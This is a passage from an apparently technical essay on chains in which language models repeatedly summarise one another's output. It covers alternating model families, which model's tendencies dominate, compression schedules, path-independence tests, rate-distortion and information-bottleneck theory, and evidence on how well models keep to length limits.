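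Whether an item survived also depended on the text around it. Ghafouri and Ferrara tested arguments for and against allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes. About 34 per cent of the environmental argument's key ideas survived when it was passed on alone, but only 14 per cent survived when it shared a text with three other arguments. In a debate about a controversial speaker at a university, the free speech argument showed the opposite pattern, with 18 per cent surviving alone and 27 per cent alongside other arguments. A fixed ranking of items by importance could not produce both results. If a model's abstraction is the grouping of sources by end state, it groups whole texts, and researchers cannot work it out by testing one fact at a time.

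These experiments show both kinds of end state from one model under one instruction. The library chains still named Riverside after 100 steps, while the sweetener chains had lost nearly all trace of how confident their sources were. To measure the balance, researchers would need many different reports and many chains from each. Ghafouri and Ferrara's library experiment had 100 chains but only one article. With fifty articles on different events, researchers could test whether final summaries of the same article resemble one another more than they resemble summaries of the other articles. If not, the end state reflects the kernel. Otherwise, any details shared by summaries of one article but missing from the rest are what the chain has kept from its source, at least for that number of steps.

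## Chains that alternate between model families

If a single-model chain keeps the number of deaths in a flood but drops the cause, the reason may be that the deaths matter more or that the model is biased towards figures. An *alternating chain*, which switches between models of different families, can help distinguish these explanations.

Suppose model A drops the cause in 1 per cent of its summaries and model B drops it in 30 per cent, independently at each step, and that neither model restores the cause once it has gone. After twenty steps, the cause survives in 82 per cent of A's own chains and in fewer than 0.1 per cent of B's. If the two models take turns, it survives in 0.99¹⁰ × 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.6 per cent, of chains. An alternating chain therefore loses most of what either model often drops.

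It is much less reliable for content that models add or alter. If one model calms the tone of every text and the other barely changes it, the alternating chain will still end up calm.

### What a pair of models conserves

Let K_A and K_B be the transition kernels of the two models. If A goes first, the kernel for a two-step round from text x to text z is the sum of K_A(y | x) K_B(z | y) over every intermediate text y. This kernel is the same in every round, so the theory of single-model chains applies to the texts at the ends of rounds. Geng and colleagues point out that a chain that switches prompts has a single kernel if its state includes both the text and the prompt in use. Similarly, a chain that alternates between models has a single kernel if its state includes both the text and the model whose turn it is, and this method is equivalent to analyzing the chain by rounds.

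A distinction is a function f that sorts texts into classes, such as texts about floods and texts about fires. A model conserves f if every summary it could write belongs to the same class as the text it received. If A and B both conserve f, each summary in a chain has the same class as the text before it, so the source's class is preserved for any order of the models and any number of steps. Occasional errors add up slowly. If A changes the class once in a thousand summaries and B three times in a thousand, the class has changed in at most 4 per cent of chains after twenty alternating steps.

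For an alternating chain to preserve a distinction between two kinds of source, both models must conserve the same function of the text, even if each model preserves the distinction when working alone. Suppose model A shows that a flood was severe by describing the damage first, and removes adjectives. Model B uses the word "severe" and puts events in chronological order. Each model can read its own sign and pass it on, so both single-model chains distinguish severe floods from mild ones. In the alternating chain, A removes the adjective and B then undoes the ordering, so the difference disappears in two steps. An alternating chain therefore tests whether each model keeps information in a form that the other also preserves. Loss of the information could mean that the models have different concepts, or only that they write differently.

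A pair of models can also conserve a distinction that neither conserves alone. Suppose a report names the cause of a flood only in its opening sentence. Model A reads only the opening sentence of any text and writes a summary that starts with a stock sentence and ends with what it read. Model B reads only the closing sentence and writes a summary that starts with what it read and ends with a stock sentence.

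1. If A works alone, its first summary has the cause at the end. Its second summary misses it.
2. If B works alone, it misses the cause at the first step.
3. If they take turns and A starts, the cause moves from the opening to the end and back again for ever.
4. If they take turns and B starts, the cause is lost immediately.

Real models do not read like this, but a weaker version is plausible. One model might tend to move a fact into a subordinate clause and, working alone, would soon drop it, while the other tends to bring the fact back to the front. The detail's survival then depends on this particular pair of models, so it is poor evidence that the detail is a natural abstraction of the flood.

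### Order, starting model and reading points

Under strict alternation, the chain has two long-run distributions of texts, one after A's steps and one after B's. One step of A turns B's distribution into A's, and one step of B turns it back. By the Telephone Theorem, texts from both distributions carry the same amount of information about the source in the long run. Their wording, length and tone may still differ, so researchers should examine them separately rather than pool them into a mixture that neither model produces.

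Strict alternation also makes cycles harder to interpret. Single models show two-step cycles, but in an alternating chain the odd-numbered and even-numbered texts would differ without such a cycle, because different models wrote them. Researchers can separate the two effects by giving each model two steps at a time (A, A, B, B) or by adding a third model to the rotation.

A random order avoids this problem. If a coin toss picks the model at each step, the kernel is the average of K_A and K_B. Distinctions that both models conserve still survive, but relayed ones generally don't. In the example with the opening and closing sentences, a chain that starts with A keeps the cause only while the tosses alternate. The chance of that over twenty steps is 1 in 524,288. Running the same sources in strictly alternating and random order would help show which details depend on a relay.

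In long blocks, such as ten steps by model A followed by ten by model B, each model can bring the text near the end state it would reach alone. Long blocks show whether B keeps the content that was stable under A. But the text at the end of a block mostly reflects the last model, especially if that model has strong tendencies.

The starting model matters most for details that disappear early. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's relays through Gemini, percentages and quotations mostly disappeared within three steps. The second model in a chain may never see such details, even if it would have kept them. Researchers should run each pair of models in both orders.

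If two twenty-step chains alternate between models A and B but start with different models, they also end with different models. A difference between their final texts could therefore come from either the starting model or the finishing model. A better comparison is between step 19 of the chain that A started and step 20 of the chain that B started, since A wrote both texts.

When two models alternate in a chain of twenty steps, each writes only ten summaries. Single-model chains of both ten and twenty steps are useful for comparison, because otherwise a difference might come only from how many summaries each model wrote.

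### When the stronger pull wins

The tone of a text can show how one model comes to dominate a chain. Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how alarming a summary sounds. At each step, model A moves the score halfway to A's default of 2, and model B moves it a tenth of the way to B's default of 8. A chain that uses only A settles at 2, and one that uses only B settles at 8.

If the text is at x, A changes it to 0.5x + 1 and B changes it to 0.9x + 0.8. In the long run, the text settles at a after each of A's steps and at b after each of B's, where a = 0.5b + 1 and b = 0.9a + 0.8. This gives a of about 2.55 and b of about 3.09, both far from 5, the midpoint between the defaults.

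In general, suppose A moves the text a fraction α of the way to its default d_A, and B moves it a fraction β of the way to d_B. The value after A's steps is then

(α d_A + (1 − α) β d_B) / (α + β − αβ).

In the example, A's default has ten-elevenths of the weight after A's steps and nine-elevenths after B's. The source does not appear in the formula. Each round multiplies the difference between two sources by 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so two reports that began 8 points apart differ by less than 0.003 after twenty steps.

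The order of the models changes the figures:

| Order of steps | Value after A | Value after B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict alternation | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Random order (long-run average) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Blocks of ten, read at the end of each block | 2.0 | 5.9 |

The two models differ completely in how alarming they tend to make a flood sound. Their summaries have nearly the same tone in the strict alternation only because A affects the tone more strongly than the other model does. Someone who looked only at those summaries might wrongly conclude that the models have the same tendency.

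The same problem can make different pairs seem to agree. If a model C moves texts a tenth of the way to a default of 5, its chain with A settles at 2.3 after A's steps and 2.5 after C's. This is close to the result for A and B, although B's default is three points higher than C's. The experiment should therefore use pairs that have no model in common.

Research on human learning has found similar effects. In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018) simulated iterated learning with learners who had different priors. Each learner saw ten sentences in an artificial language, some of which followed a grammatical rule, and wrote ten for the next learner. Half the learners had a weak prior and expected 67 per cent of sentences to follow the rule, while the other half had a strong prior and expected 9 per cent to follow it. Each chain with only one kind of learner settled at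 the rate its learners expected, as the theory of convergence to the prior predicts.

In the mixed chains, 27 per cent of sentences followed the rule, although the average prior was 38 per cent. Learners with weak priors followed it 36 per cent of the time, far below their usual 67 per cent. For learners with strong priors, the rate rose only from 9 per cent to 17.5 per cent.

The pull model accounts for these numbers. After ten sentences, a Bayesian learner with the weak prior moves 3/13 of the way from the evidence to that prior, and one with the strong prior moves 11/21 of the way. If each learner's type is random, these pulls give 36 and 17.5 per cent, as in the simulation. Strict alternation would give 30 and 19 per cent.

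A small minority can also dominate. In another simulation, 95 per cent of learners had no preference and 5 per cent strongly favoured the rule, yet the population followed it almost 80 per cent of the time. A rotation of twenty models could therefore end up reflecting the preferences of just one.

Navarro and colleagues also found that strong learners dominate more when each learner passes on more information. With n sentences, the pulls in the first example are 3/(3 + n) and 11/(11 + n). Both shrink as n grows, but the weak learner's shrinks faster, so the strong learner's pull is 1.2 times the weak learner's with one sentence, 2.3 times with ten and 3.4 times with a hundred. If models behave similarly, longer summaries may slow the loss of the source without reducing the stronger model's influence on the end state.

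In the extreme case, a learner ignores its input. Navarro and colleagues imagined jurors who vote in turn and can see the previous vote. "Goats" ignore it and vote for the plaintiff 40 per cent of the time. "Sheep" start with a 60 per cent belief in favour of the plaintiff and treat the previous vote as 90 per cent reliable. In all-sheep juries, votes for the plaintiff tend towards 67 per cent, but in an equal mixture they settle at 43 per cent, close to the goats' figure. In a summary chain, one step by a model that ignored its input would remove all information about the source.

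Mixing learners can also hide their differences. In one simulation, three kinds of learner sorted objects into two categories. They differed in how unequal they made the categories when each kind had its own chain, but became nearly indistinguishable in this respect in mixed chains. Mixing had only a modest effect on the extent to which neighbouring objects ended up in the same category. Researchers would therefore have to check each property of a summary separately, because one model may dominate the tone but not the choice of facts.

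Navarro and colleagues then built chains from Australians' and Americans' answers to questions about Australian politics. The people with more extreme biases again had the most influence. Language models are not strictly Bayesian learners, but the effect requires only that some participants change what they receive more than others do.

### The handover test

A *handover test* can help distinguish shared conservation from dominance and relays. Researchers first run the alternating chain until its content stops changing systematically, and save the texts after A's steps and after B's. They then give each text separately to A, B and a third model, C, from another family. Each model summarises the text and then repeatedly summarises its own output, while the researchers check whether the content stays the same.

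| How the content survived | A alone | B alone | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models conserve it | Stays | Stays | Stays if C also conserves it |
| The models relay it | At least one of A and B loses it | At least one of A and B loses it | Likely to disappear unless C conserves it |
| One model's pull dominates | Moves to A's default | Moves to B's default | Moves to C's default |

Each model should run alone for about as many steps as its own chains normally need to settle. In the example with the alarming tone, the value after A's steps is 2.5. One step by B raises it only to 3.1, a change that noise could easily hide. After ten steps by B it reaches 6.1, and after twenty it reaches 7.3.

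Adding a third model, C, tests whether the result extends beyond the original pair. The content might survive between A and B only because their summaries reached wording that both happen to preserve, in which case C might drop it immediately. If C keeps the content, that explanation becomes less likely.

But C might keep almost anything in a text that is already short. To test this, C can also be given a text that is as long as the end state and describes the same flood, but uses details that the alternating chain discarded. If C preserves both texts equally well, its success with the end state is uninformative. If C keeps the end state's details and drops the others, this supports the idea that the models tend to keep the same details.

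The test can't distinguish shared conservation from a shared default. If all three models have a default of 2, a text at 2 stays there whichever model receives it. Models trained on much of the same data could easily share a default in this way. Giving C end states from many different sources and checking whether it keeps them distinct would help show whether the stable content came from the reports.

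### Experiments with mixed chains

The known experiments with mixed chains used paraphrasing, translation or other kinds of rewriting, not summarization. They still provide evidence on whether a mixed chain behaves like an average of its models.

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* includes a method for estimating defaults and pulls from data. For each model and task, the team started five chains from each of 20 texts and ran them for fifty steps. They then fitted a straight line:

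value after 50 steps = I + s × value in the source.

The slope s is the share of the difference between sources that remains. If s lies between −1 and 1, applying the line repeatedly leads to the value that it leaves unchanged, I/(1 − s), which is the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − s, which is 0 when differences between sources remain in full and 1 when they have vanished. For the invented models A and B, the line for one round is 1.7 + 0.45 times the starting value, so the position is 1.7/0.55, or 3.1, and the strength is 0.55.

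Two models can have similar strengths over fifty steps but different pulls per step, and the difference in pull determines which model dominates. If the pull is constant, a strength of 0.90 corresponds to a pull of about 4.5 per cent per step and a strength of 0.99 to about 8.8 per cent, nearly twice as much.

A straight line can also mislead when a chain has more than one attractor. The positivity of texts from Llama-3-8B clustered around two values, so a single estimated attractor position could lie between the two, where few texts end.

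The team also alternated Llama-3-8B with Mistral-7B, starting some chains with each model. The models rephrased a text, took inspiration from it or continued it. The mixed chains' attractors often lay between those of the two single-model chains, but not always.

Constant pulls towards fixed defaults can't produce a position outside that range, since the formula gives a weighted average. One explanation is that the properties interact. For example, one model might shorten texts, and the other might treat short texts more positively than long ones. Estimation error could also explain it, because noise can easily put a third position outside two that almost coincide. In the main experiments, the two models' positions clearly differed only for positivity, where Mistral's was higher by between 0.15 and 0.64 on a scale from −1 to 1. For toxicity, difficulty and length, the estimates were compatible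 with no difference.

Mohamed and colleagues studied factual accuracy, which is closer to what a summary chain would measure. They translated 150 news articles from English into another language and back, 100 times. In the mixed chains, either Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B, chosen at random, did each translation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged how many of the small factual claims in each text agreed with the original. The table gives the average gradient of this score; a more negative number means accuracy fell faster.

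| Language between the English versions | Llama alone | Mistral alone | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | −0.004 | −0.007 | −0.007 |
| Thai | −0.018 | −0.038 | −0.035 |

Mohamed and colleagues describe the mixture as slightly worse than either model in French, though on this measure it equals Mistral to three decimal places. In Thai, the mixture is much closer to Mistral than to Llama. Both results fit the calculation about omissions, in which the model that omits more has the greater influence. But the evidence is weak, because the standard errors are about half the size of the figures.

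The results for rephrasing are harder to explain in this way. With 30 news articles, chains that mixed Llama and Mistral lost more than chains of either model alone, and adding a third model, Gemma, increased the loss further. If each model dropped facts independently at its own fixed rate, the loss in a mixed chain would fall between the losses in the single-model chains.

Perhaps a single model soon settles on wording that it can repeat with little further loss, while a partner keeps changing that wording. The models may also mark the same information differently, as in the example of the severe flood. In either case, when an alternating chain loses a detail, researchers can't assume that one of the models would have lost it on its own. But in a more complicated translation experiment, adding Gemma slightly slowed the loss, so using more models is not harmful in itself.

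Wang and colleagues tested whether switching models would break the two-step cycles that appear when one model paraphrases its own output. They had GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B paraphrase whole paragraphs in the same chain, and the cycle persisted. With four models taking turns, a text and the one two steps earlier usually come from different models, so a single model's tendency towards certain wording can't explain the pattern.

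Wang and colleagues also used Llama3-8B to measure the perplexity of texts that other models had written, which is how improbable each text was under Llama given the one before it. The perplexity fell as the chain went on. They conclude that the models tend towards a shared statistical optimum.

This is the closest of these experiments to a handover test, because a model that did not write the text evaluates it. However, it measures only how predictable the wording is. The text could become more predictable because common phrases replace unusual ones, even if the models do not agree about what matters in the paragraph. Paraphrasing is also reversible, so almost any competent model may produce a two-step cycle.

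In a more recent test, Geng and colleagues alternated GPT-4o mini with DeepSeek V4 Flash for fifty rephrasings of sentences from book summaries. Alternating models did not stop some sentences from coming back word for word. But there are few sensible ways to rephrase a sentence, and the models had instructions to keep its meaning, so a repeated sentence is weak evidence of a shared abstraction.

The strongest convergence comes from a chain that alternates between text and images. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to LLaVA, a model that describes images, and used each description as the prompt for the next image. They ran 700 chains for 100 iterations each at seven temperature settings. The images converged on twelve dominant motifs, including stormy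 lighthouses and palatial interiors.

Milton's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer* reproduces the publisher's account of one chain, which began with a prompt describing a prime minister studying documents about a fragile peace deal. The first image showed a man in a suit, the 34th a classical library and the last a luxurious sitting room with red sofas. Chains converged in the same way when the team repeated the task with four image generators and four describers. Hintze attributes much of this convergence to the training data, since the models learned from the kinds of things people photograph.

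Hintze and colleagues therefore show a clear case of different models settling on similar content and losing the original subject. The agreement between pairs of models seems to reflect tendencies the models share, though in a summary chain it would look like strong evidence for the hypothesis. The experiment differs from the proposed design because the two models do different tasks, and neither can run the chain alone for comparison. Translating between words and images also loses much more information than a summary needs to.

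In runs of up to 1,000 iterations, the images settled into one of these motifs after about 100 iterations but sometimes switched suddenly to another several hundred iterations later. With twelve motifs, the motif alone can carry at most about 3.6 bits of information about the original prompt, and each switch that does not depend on the prompt would reduce that further.

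## Schedules of compression

A chain of paraphrases or translations can stay at roughly the same length indefinitely, but a summary is normally shorter than the text it summarises. If every step shortens the text, the only possible fixed point is an empty text. A 1,024-word report on a flood, halved at each step, is one word long after ten steps. If each step cuts a fifth instead, about twelve words remain after twenty steps.

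Researchers have to define a fixed point at a set length, L. Random sampling rarely produces the same summary twice, so a summary can usefully be counted as fixed when further steps at length L change its content no more than it ordinarily varies between runs. The compression schedule then has two phases, a descent that lowers the length limit to L and a hold that keeps it there for further steps.

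The instruction and the kernel both change at every step of the descent, so the theory of fixed points and stationary distributions applies only to the hold. The Markov condition applies to both phases.

The wording of the limit also matters. "At most 64 words" allows the text to keep shrinking during the hold. In *Exploration of Summarization by Generative Language Models for Automated Scoring* (2025), GPT-5's summaries of essays averaged about 274 tokens under a limit of 512. "Exactly 64 words" forces a model that receives 58 words to add six, which may introduce something that the source never contained. A range, such as 58 to 70 words, reduces both problems.

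### What each schedule isolates

The table shows how seven schedules would treat a 1,024-word source.

| Schedule | Word limits | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| One large cut | 64 | What a model selects when it sees the whole source |
| Equal halvings | 512, 256, 128, 64 | The effect of selecting repeatedly at the same ratio |
| Steep, then gentle | 128, 102, 81, 64 | The influence of the model that cuts first |
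| Gentle, then steep | 813, 645, 512, 64 | The influence of the model that cuts last |
| Constant limit | 64, 64, 64, 64 | Drift once the length has stopped changing |
| Free length | None | How far a model shortens a text when nothing forces it to |
| Summarise, then expand | 64, 256, 64, 256 | What a model adds when it has room |

Each halving removes the same proportion of the text but a different number of words. The four steps from 1,024 words to 64 remove 960 words in total, 512 of them in the first step. If models A and B take turns and A starts, A removes 640 words and B removes 320, which is another reason to run each pair in both orders.

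The uneven schedules create this imbalance on purpose. With a steep first cut, the first model removes 896 of the 960 words, so the chain mainly tests whether the other models keep the content it selected. With a steep last cut, the last model has 512 words to choose from, and the earlier models mostly affect the wording and minor details. If both schedules lead to the same content, it matters little which model made the main selection.

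Ghafouri and Ferrara's relays used free length, meaning no word limit, and the article about libraries still shrank. Free length makes models hard to compare, because a model that tends to write 40 words will keep fewer facts than one that tends to write 100, even if both rank the facts identically. In an alternating chain, the terser model largely sets the length, since its partner can't restore the facts it dropped. Free length is still useful in a pilot run, to find lengths to hold constant that suit the models' usual style of summary.

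Repeatedly summarising and expanding a text lets the models add their own assumptions. For example, a 64-word summary might say that a river burst its banks after a storm and three people died. If asked to expand this to 256 words, a model could add power cuts, rescue boats and a statement from the mayor, because reports on floods often mention them. The next summary might keep the power cuts and drop the storm. Over many loops, the text should move towards the model's prior, as in iterated learning.

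Loops of summary and expansion are a poor way to find out what the source determines, because each expansion can add plausible made-up details. They are a good stress test for the same reason, since content that survives twenty loops was kept every time those details could have replaced it. A detail may also disappear from a summary and return correctly in the expansion, either because the model inferred it from what remained or because the event was in its training data. Using reports on fictional events rules out the second explanation.

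### The path-independence test

If the source determines what is worth keeping in 64 words, the route to 64 words should make little difference. Researchers can test this by taking the same 1,024-word report along three routes:

- **Single cut:** one step from 1,024 words to 64.
- **Halvings:** four steps, to 512, 256, 128 and 64 words.
- **Halvings with a hold:** the same four steps, followed by twelve more at 64 words.

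The experimenters list the facts in the source report, run each route perhaps fifty times and record which facts each final text contains. Two runs of the same route will differ, so the overlap between routes has to be compared with the overlap within each route. Suppose every final text contains eight facts, and two texts produced by cutting the report to its final length in a single step share six of them on average. If a single-step text also shares six on average with a text produced by repeated halving, the route has made no detectable difference. If they share only four, the intermediate texts have changed which facts are kept.

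Comparing the halvings with and without the hold also tests whether the content had settled by the fourth text, the first to reach 64 words. If the content keeps changing over the next twelve steps, it had not yet settled.

The routes also differ in how many times a model rewrites the text. If an important fact has a 5 per cent chance of being lost at each step, it survives 95 per cent of single cuts, 81 per cent of the four-step chains and 44 per cent of the sixteen-step chains. The routes would then disagree even if every model always aimed for the same content. Adding steps to the single cut at a constant limit of 64 solves this. Three extra steps give it as many steps as the halvings, and fifteen give it as many as the halvings with a hold.

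A further control would show every model the source as well as the previous text. Brach and Galke Poech revise their summaries this way, so a fact that one version omits can return in the next. If the routes agree when the models can see the source but disagree when they can't, the disagreement comes from information lost along the way, not from the repeated rewriting.

If all the routes agreed, the source, the length and the models would together determine the content. Researchers could then treat a report as having a single 64-word content for each pair of models, and compare that content across pairs. But a crude rule can also produce agreement. A program that copies the first 64 words of whatever it receives passes the test, because the first 64 words of a report are still the first 64 after it is cut to 128, and a hold leaves them unchanged. A model that writes the same 64 words in response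 to every report also passes, so the test needs several different reports.

### Ideal summarisers can depend on the path

Failing the test is also ambiguous. Imagine a summariser that always chooses the most valuable set of facts that fits the limit, and three facts that it can't abbreviate:

| Fact | Words needed | Value to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Which town flooded | 8 | 16 |
| A bridge is closed | 6 | 6 |
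| Why the defences failed | 20 | 15 |

All three facts would need 34 words, so the best 28-word summary keeps the town and the defences, with a value of 31. If the text is cut straight to 14 words, the best summary keeps the town and the bridge, with a value of 22. If it is first cut to 28 words, the bridge is already gone, and the explanation about the defences is too long for 14 words. Only the town remains, with a value of 16 rather than 22, even though each cut was the best available.

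Information theory has a general version of this problem. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest number of bits per symbol that can describe a source with an average error of at most D. A coarse description with error D₁ needs R(D₁) bits per symbol, and one with a smaller error D₂ needs R(D₂). A source is *successively refinable* if the coarse description can be sent first and then refined to error D₂ with only R(D₂) − R(D₁) more bits per symbol, so that two stages take no more bits than one.

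Equitz and Cover found the necessary and sufficient condition for successive refinement in 1991, and *On Finite Blocklength Lossy Source Coding* (2023) reproduces their theorem. Let X be the source, X̂₂ the fine description and X̂₁ the coarse one. Each description must use the fewest bits that its permitted error allows, and the three must form a Markov chain, which *Universality of Logarithmic Loss in Lossy Compression* (2017) gives as X − X̂₂ − X̂₁. This means that, given the fine description, the source provides no further information about the coarse one.

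A chain of summaries always has this structure, so we can use the theorem to determine when a chain can be ideal at both lengths. The chain in the bridge example can't be, because the best 14-word summary contains a fact missing from the best 28-word summary.

Many standard sources meet the condition, including Gaussian sources (whose values follow a bell curve) with squared error, Laplacian sources with absolute error, and any source of independent discrete symbols when the error is the share of wrong symbols. But *Strong Successive Refinability and Rate-Distortion-Complexity Tradeoff* (2015) notes that symmetric mixtures of Gaussians with squared error do not. Refinability can thus depend on both the source and the measure of error. Written reports are not sequences of independent symbols, and there is no agreed measure of error for them, so the theorem can't predict which reports would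 pass the test.

Path dependence alone can't refute the natural abstraction hypothesis, since even ideal summarisers with a single standard of importance may produce different final summaries along different routes. This explanation is weaker for redundant content, such as the flood itself, which any intermediate summary preserves if it keeps the substance of even one paragraph. A chain that lost the flood along one route but not another would be harder to reconcile with the hypothesis than one that lost the closed bridge.

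### Length against relevance

The values in the example were arbitrary. The *information bottleneck*, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999, replaces them with mutual information. Let X be the source, T the summary and Y whatever the reader wants to know. The summariser sees only X, and chooses the probability of each summary for each source so as to minimise

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y).

I(X; T) is the number of bits that the summary T retains about the source X, and I(T; Y) is the number of bits that it provides about Y. The number β sets how many bits about X are worth keeping to gain one bit about Y. *The Multi-layer Information Bottleneck Problem* (2017) expresses the same trade-off by fixing a minimum for I(T; Y) and minimizing I(X; T) subject to that constraint.

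Suppose a report names one of eight equally likely rivers, which takes three bits, and independently names one of four equally likely causes, which takes two. If the reader wants to know only the river, each bit in an ideal summary provides one bit of relevant information, up to three. More bits would add length but no relevant information, so an ideal summary omits the cause.

*The Multi-layer Information Bottleneck Problem* uses a source with two independent parts like these to show that successive refinement can fail when each stage has a different target. If model A writes an ideal summary for people who care about the river, the summary leaves out the cause, so model B can't use it to write a summary for people who care about the cause. Alternating between two models that select for different information can therefore produce path dependence even where neither model would alone.

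Applying the bottleneck to real summaries involves two compromises. Word count only approximates information in bits, because one model can put the same information into fewer words than another. The experimenter also has to choose Y, which could be the answers to a fixed list of questions or a second reporter's independent account of the same flood. The second option is closer to Wentworth's idea of information that matters far away, since the summary would keep whatever helps predict the other account.

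Suppose a source consists of independent facts, where fact i takes up cᵢ bits of the summary and provides rᵢ bits of relevance. Including fact i changes the quantity to be minimised by cᵢ − βrᵢ, so an ideal summary includes it only if β is greater than cᵢ/rᵢ. This leads to two predictions, which are inferences from the theory and not published results. As β falls, the summary loses the facts with the least relevance per bit first, and it stays the same between one threshold and the next.

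The first prediction is that models should drop facts in a similar order. For each fact, researchers would find the smallest word limit at which most of a model's summaries still include it, then rank the facts and calculate the rank correlation between models. Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a fact's two ranks and n is the number of facts. If two models rank five facts identically except for swapping the second and third, the correlation is 0.9. A test with forty facts and only five word limits would produce many ties, so researchers would need a measure that adjusts for them, such as Kendall's tau-b. A high correlation wouldn't be conclusive, since two models that both favour opening sentences would also drop facts in a similar order.

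The second prediction is that content will plateau, staying the same over a range of lengths. In the example with the bridge, a summariser that ranked facts strictly by value per word would name the town and the bridge at every limit from 14 to 33 words. If abstractions are discrete, as Wentworth expects, different models should have plateaus at similar lengths. If content shrinks smoothly, 64 words is no more meaningful than 50 or 80. Researchers should plot content against the actual length of each summary, rather than the length requested, because a model asked for 200 words and then for 150 might write 140 both times, which would look like a plateau.

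### How closely models keep to a limit

No known study compares compression schedules in chains of summaries, though one could easily have been missed. Experiments on single texts do show whether models can follow such a schedule.

*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models with length limits from 16 to 8,192 words. When asked for an exact number of words, 23 models scored below 60 out of 100, but 19 scored above 90 when the number was only a maximum. The scoring for exact targets is harsh, since a text 10 per cent too short gets only 61, but the errors were also large. The average deviation was 13 per cent for the best model, o3-mini, 31 per cent for GPT-4o and 70 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. Summarising was the weakest of the four tasks for 19 models.

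Zhang and colleagues also asked models to report how many words they had written. In their examples, models wrote too much when the limit was short and too little when it was long, and gave wrong word counts. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported counts that matched the instruction even when its text did not. An experimenter should therefore count the words with a program.

In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the errors of three small models when summarizing government reports to target lengths between 100 and 400 words. They then paused each model at the end of every sentence and inserted a running count of its words.

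| Model | Average error, prompt only | Average error, with running count | Within 10 words, prompt only | Within 10 words, with running count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71 words | 32 words | 8% | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61 words | 21 words | 6% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 words | 16 words | 14% | 43% |

The summaries' quality ratings fell only slightly. Another remedy is to discard any text outside the permitted range and try again. At these rates, Qwen3-8B would need about sixteen attempts per step without the count and two with it. Discarding texts also changes the kernel, because it favours content that fits.

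Larger models tend to keep closer to a requested length. In *BeLLMan* (2025), models summarised 100 research papers at requested lengths of 100 to 1,000 words, and GPT-4o came closest to the targets. In *Plan-and-Write* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B missed the requested length by 2.7 per cent on average with its best prompt. Training can also help. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) improved the scores of four small models by about 21 points on average, partly by teaching them to count the words in their own output.

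Results differ on which lengths are hardest. Most models in *Plan-and-Write* were more accurate above 500 words than below. In *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization* (2025), Llama 3 became less accurate as the target grew, and the length of the source made almost no difference. In *LIFEBench*, by contrast, longer inputs lowered the scores of 21 of the 26 models. Researchers would do best to measure each model at every length in the schedule before starting any chains.

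Newer models still do not reliably keep to word limits. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) asked twenty recent models to read packets of documents about invented military crises and write a planning brief of no more than 3,000 words. Thirteen of the models exceeded the limit at least once. Gemini 3.8 Flash exceeded it every time and averaged 5,239 words, while GPT-6 Astra never did and averaged 2,333. A 64-word limit may be easier to obey, but these differences are large enough to distort an alternating chain, where a model that writes too little removes content that the schedule was meant to keep.

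Absolute word limits are safer than instructions to halve the text. Suppose a model always writes 10 per cent fewer words than asked. If the last instruction is to write 64 words, the final summary has about 58. If each of the four instructions is to halve the text received, the errors multiply and the final summary has about 42.

### What models drop as the limit tightens

The closest evidence on the order in which summaries lose information comes from *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025). In its experiments, 13 models summarised clinical trial abstracts, sections of research papers and meeting transcripts in up to 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. For each type of document, the researchers compiled a list of typical questions, such as which condition a trial treated. They answered these questions from the original document, split the answers into small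 claims and checked which claims each summary supported.

Models dropped information in a clear order. For clinical trials, the focus of the study and the condition studied appeared even in 10-word summaries, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. A topic's frequency in documents of that type did not by itself predict its place in the order. Only 26 per cent of the abstracts answered the question about adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts covered the topic fairly consistently.

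The researchers also measured whether two models included the same claims at each length. Agreement was not consistently higher within a family than between families. This supports the first prediction, but only indirectly, because the test compared which claims were present at each length, not the order in which they disappeared. The result also suggests that switching families may do less than one would hope to cancel out shared preferences.

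Models agreed most on 50-word summaries of clinical trials and on 100-word summaries of sections of papers on language technology. The researchers suggest that each type of document may have a "natural" summary length at which models agree more easily. This is a reason to look for plateaus near those lengths, but high agreement at one length doesn't show that the same content persists over a range of lengths.

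They also checked whether each claim in a short summary appeared in every longer summary of the same document, which bears directly on successive refinement. If a longer summary lacked the claim, a chain that passed through it could not have kept the claim. All the models were far more consistent than randomly chosen sentences, and stronger models were more consistent than weaker ones, though none was perfectly consistent. This suggests that with stronger models, the final summary would depend less on the path. But every summary was made from the original document in a single cut, and the newest model tested was GPT-4o.

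The order in which models lost facts matched human judgement only weakly. Experts rated the importance of the same questions, and the correlation between their ratings and what the models kept averaged 0.24. The experts also often disagreed with one another, with correlations from 0.16 for astrophysics to 0.60 for meetings, and they rated questions without writing summaries. Models could therefore lose facts in the same order as one another without following the order people would choose.

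*MA-Bench* provides newer evidence, although its briefs require planning as well as summarising. Experts listed what a good brief should contain and rated the importance of each item. The models included 57 per cent of the critically important items, 38 per cent of the important ones and 42 per cent of the slightly important ones. They favoured the most important content but did not follow the experts' ranking below that. About 60 per cent of the failures were omissions.

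Removing the limit roughly tripled the length of GPT-6 Astra's briefs, from 2,333 to 7,084 words, but raised its score only from 0.485 to 0.563, where 1 is perfect. The shorter briefs already contained most of what the model could contribute. The small gain is consistent with a plateau, though two lengths are too few to establish one.

Some content becomes vaguer instead of disappearing. One packet named seven partner governments, and a brief by Claude Opus 5 called them only "willing regional partners". Another brief by the same model, from the same packet, named all seven. In a chain, models that came after the vaguer brief could not recover the names from it, and whether researchers counted the partners as lost would depend on how finely they had divided the facts.

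## Comparing the end states that different models reach

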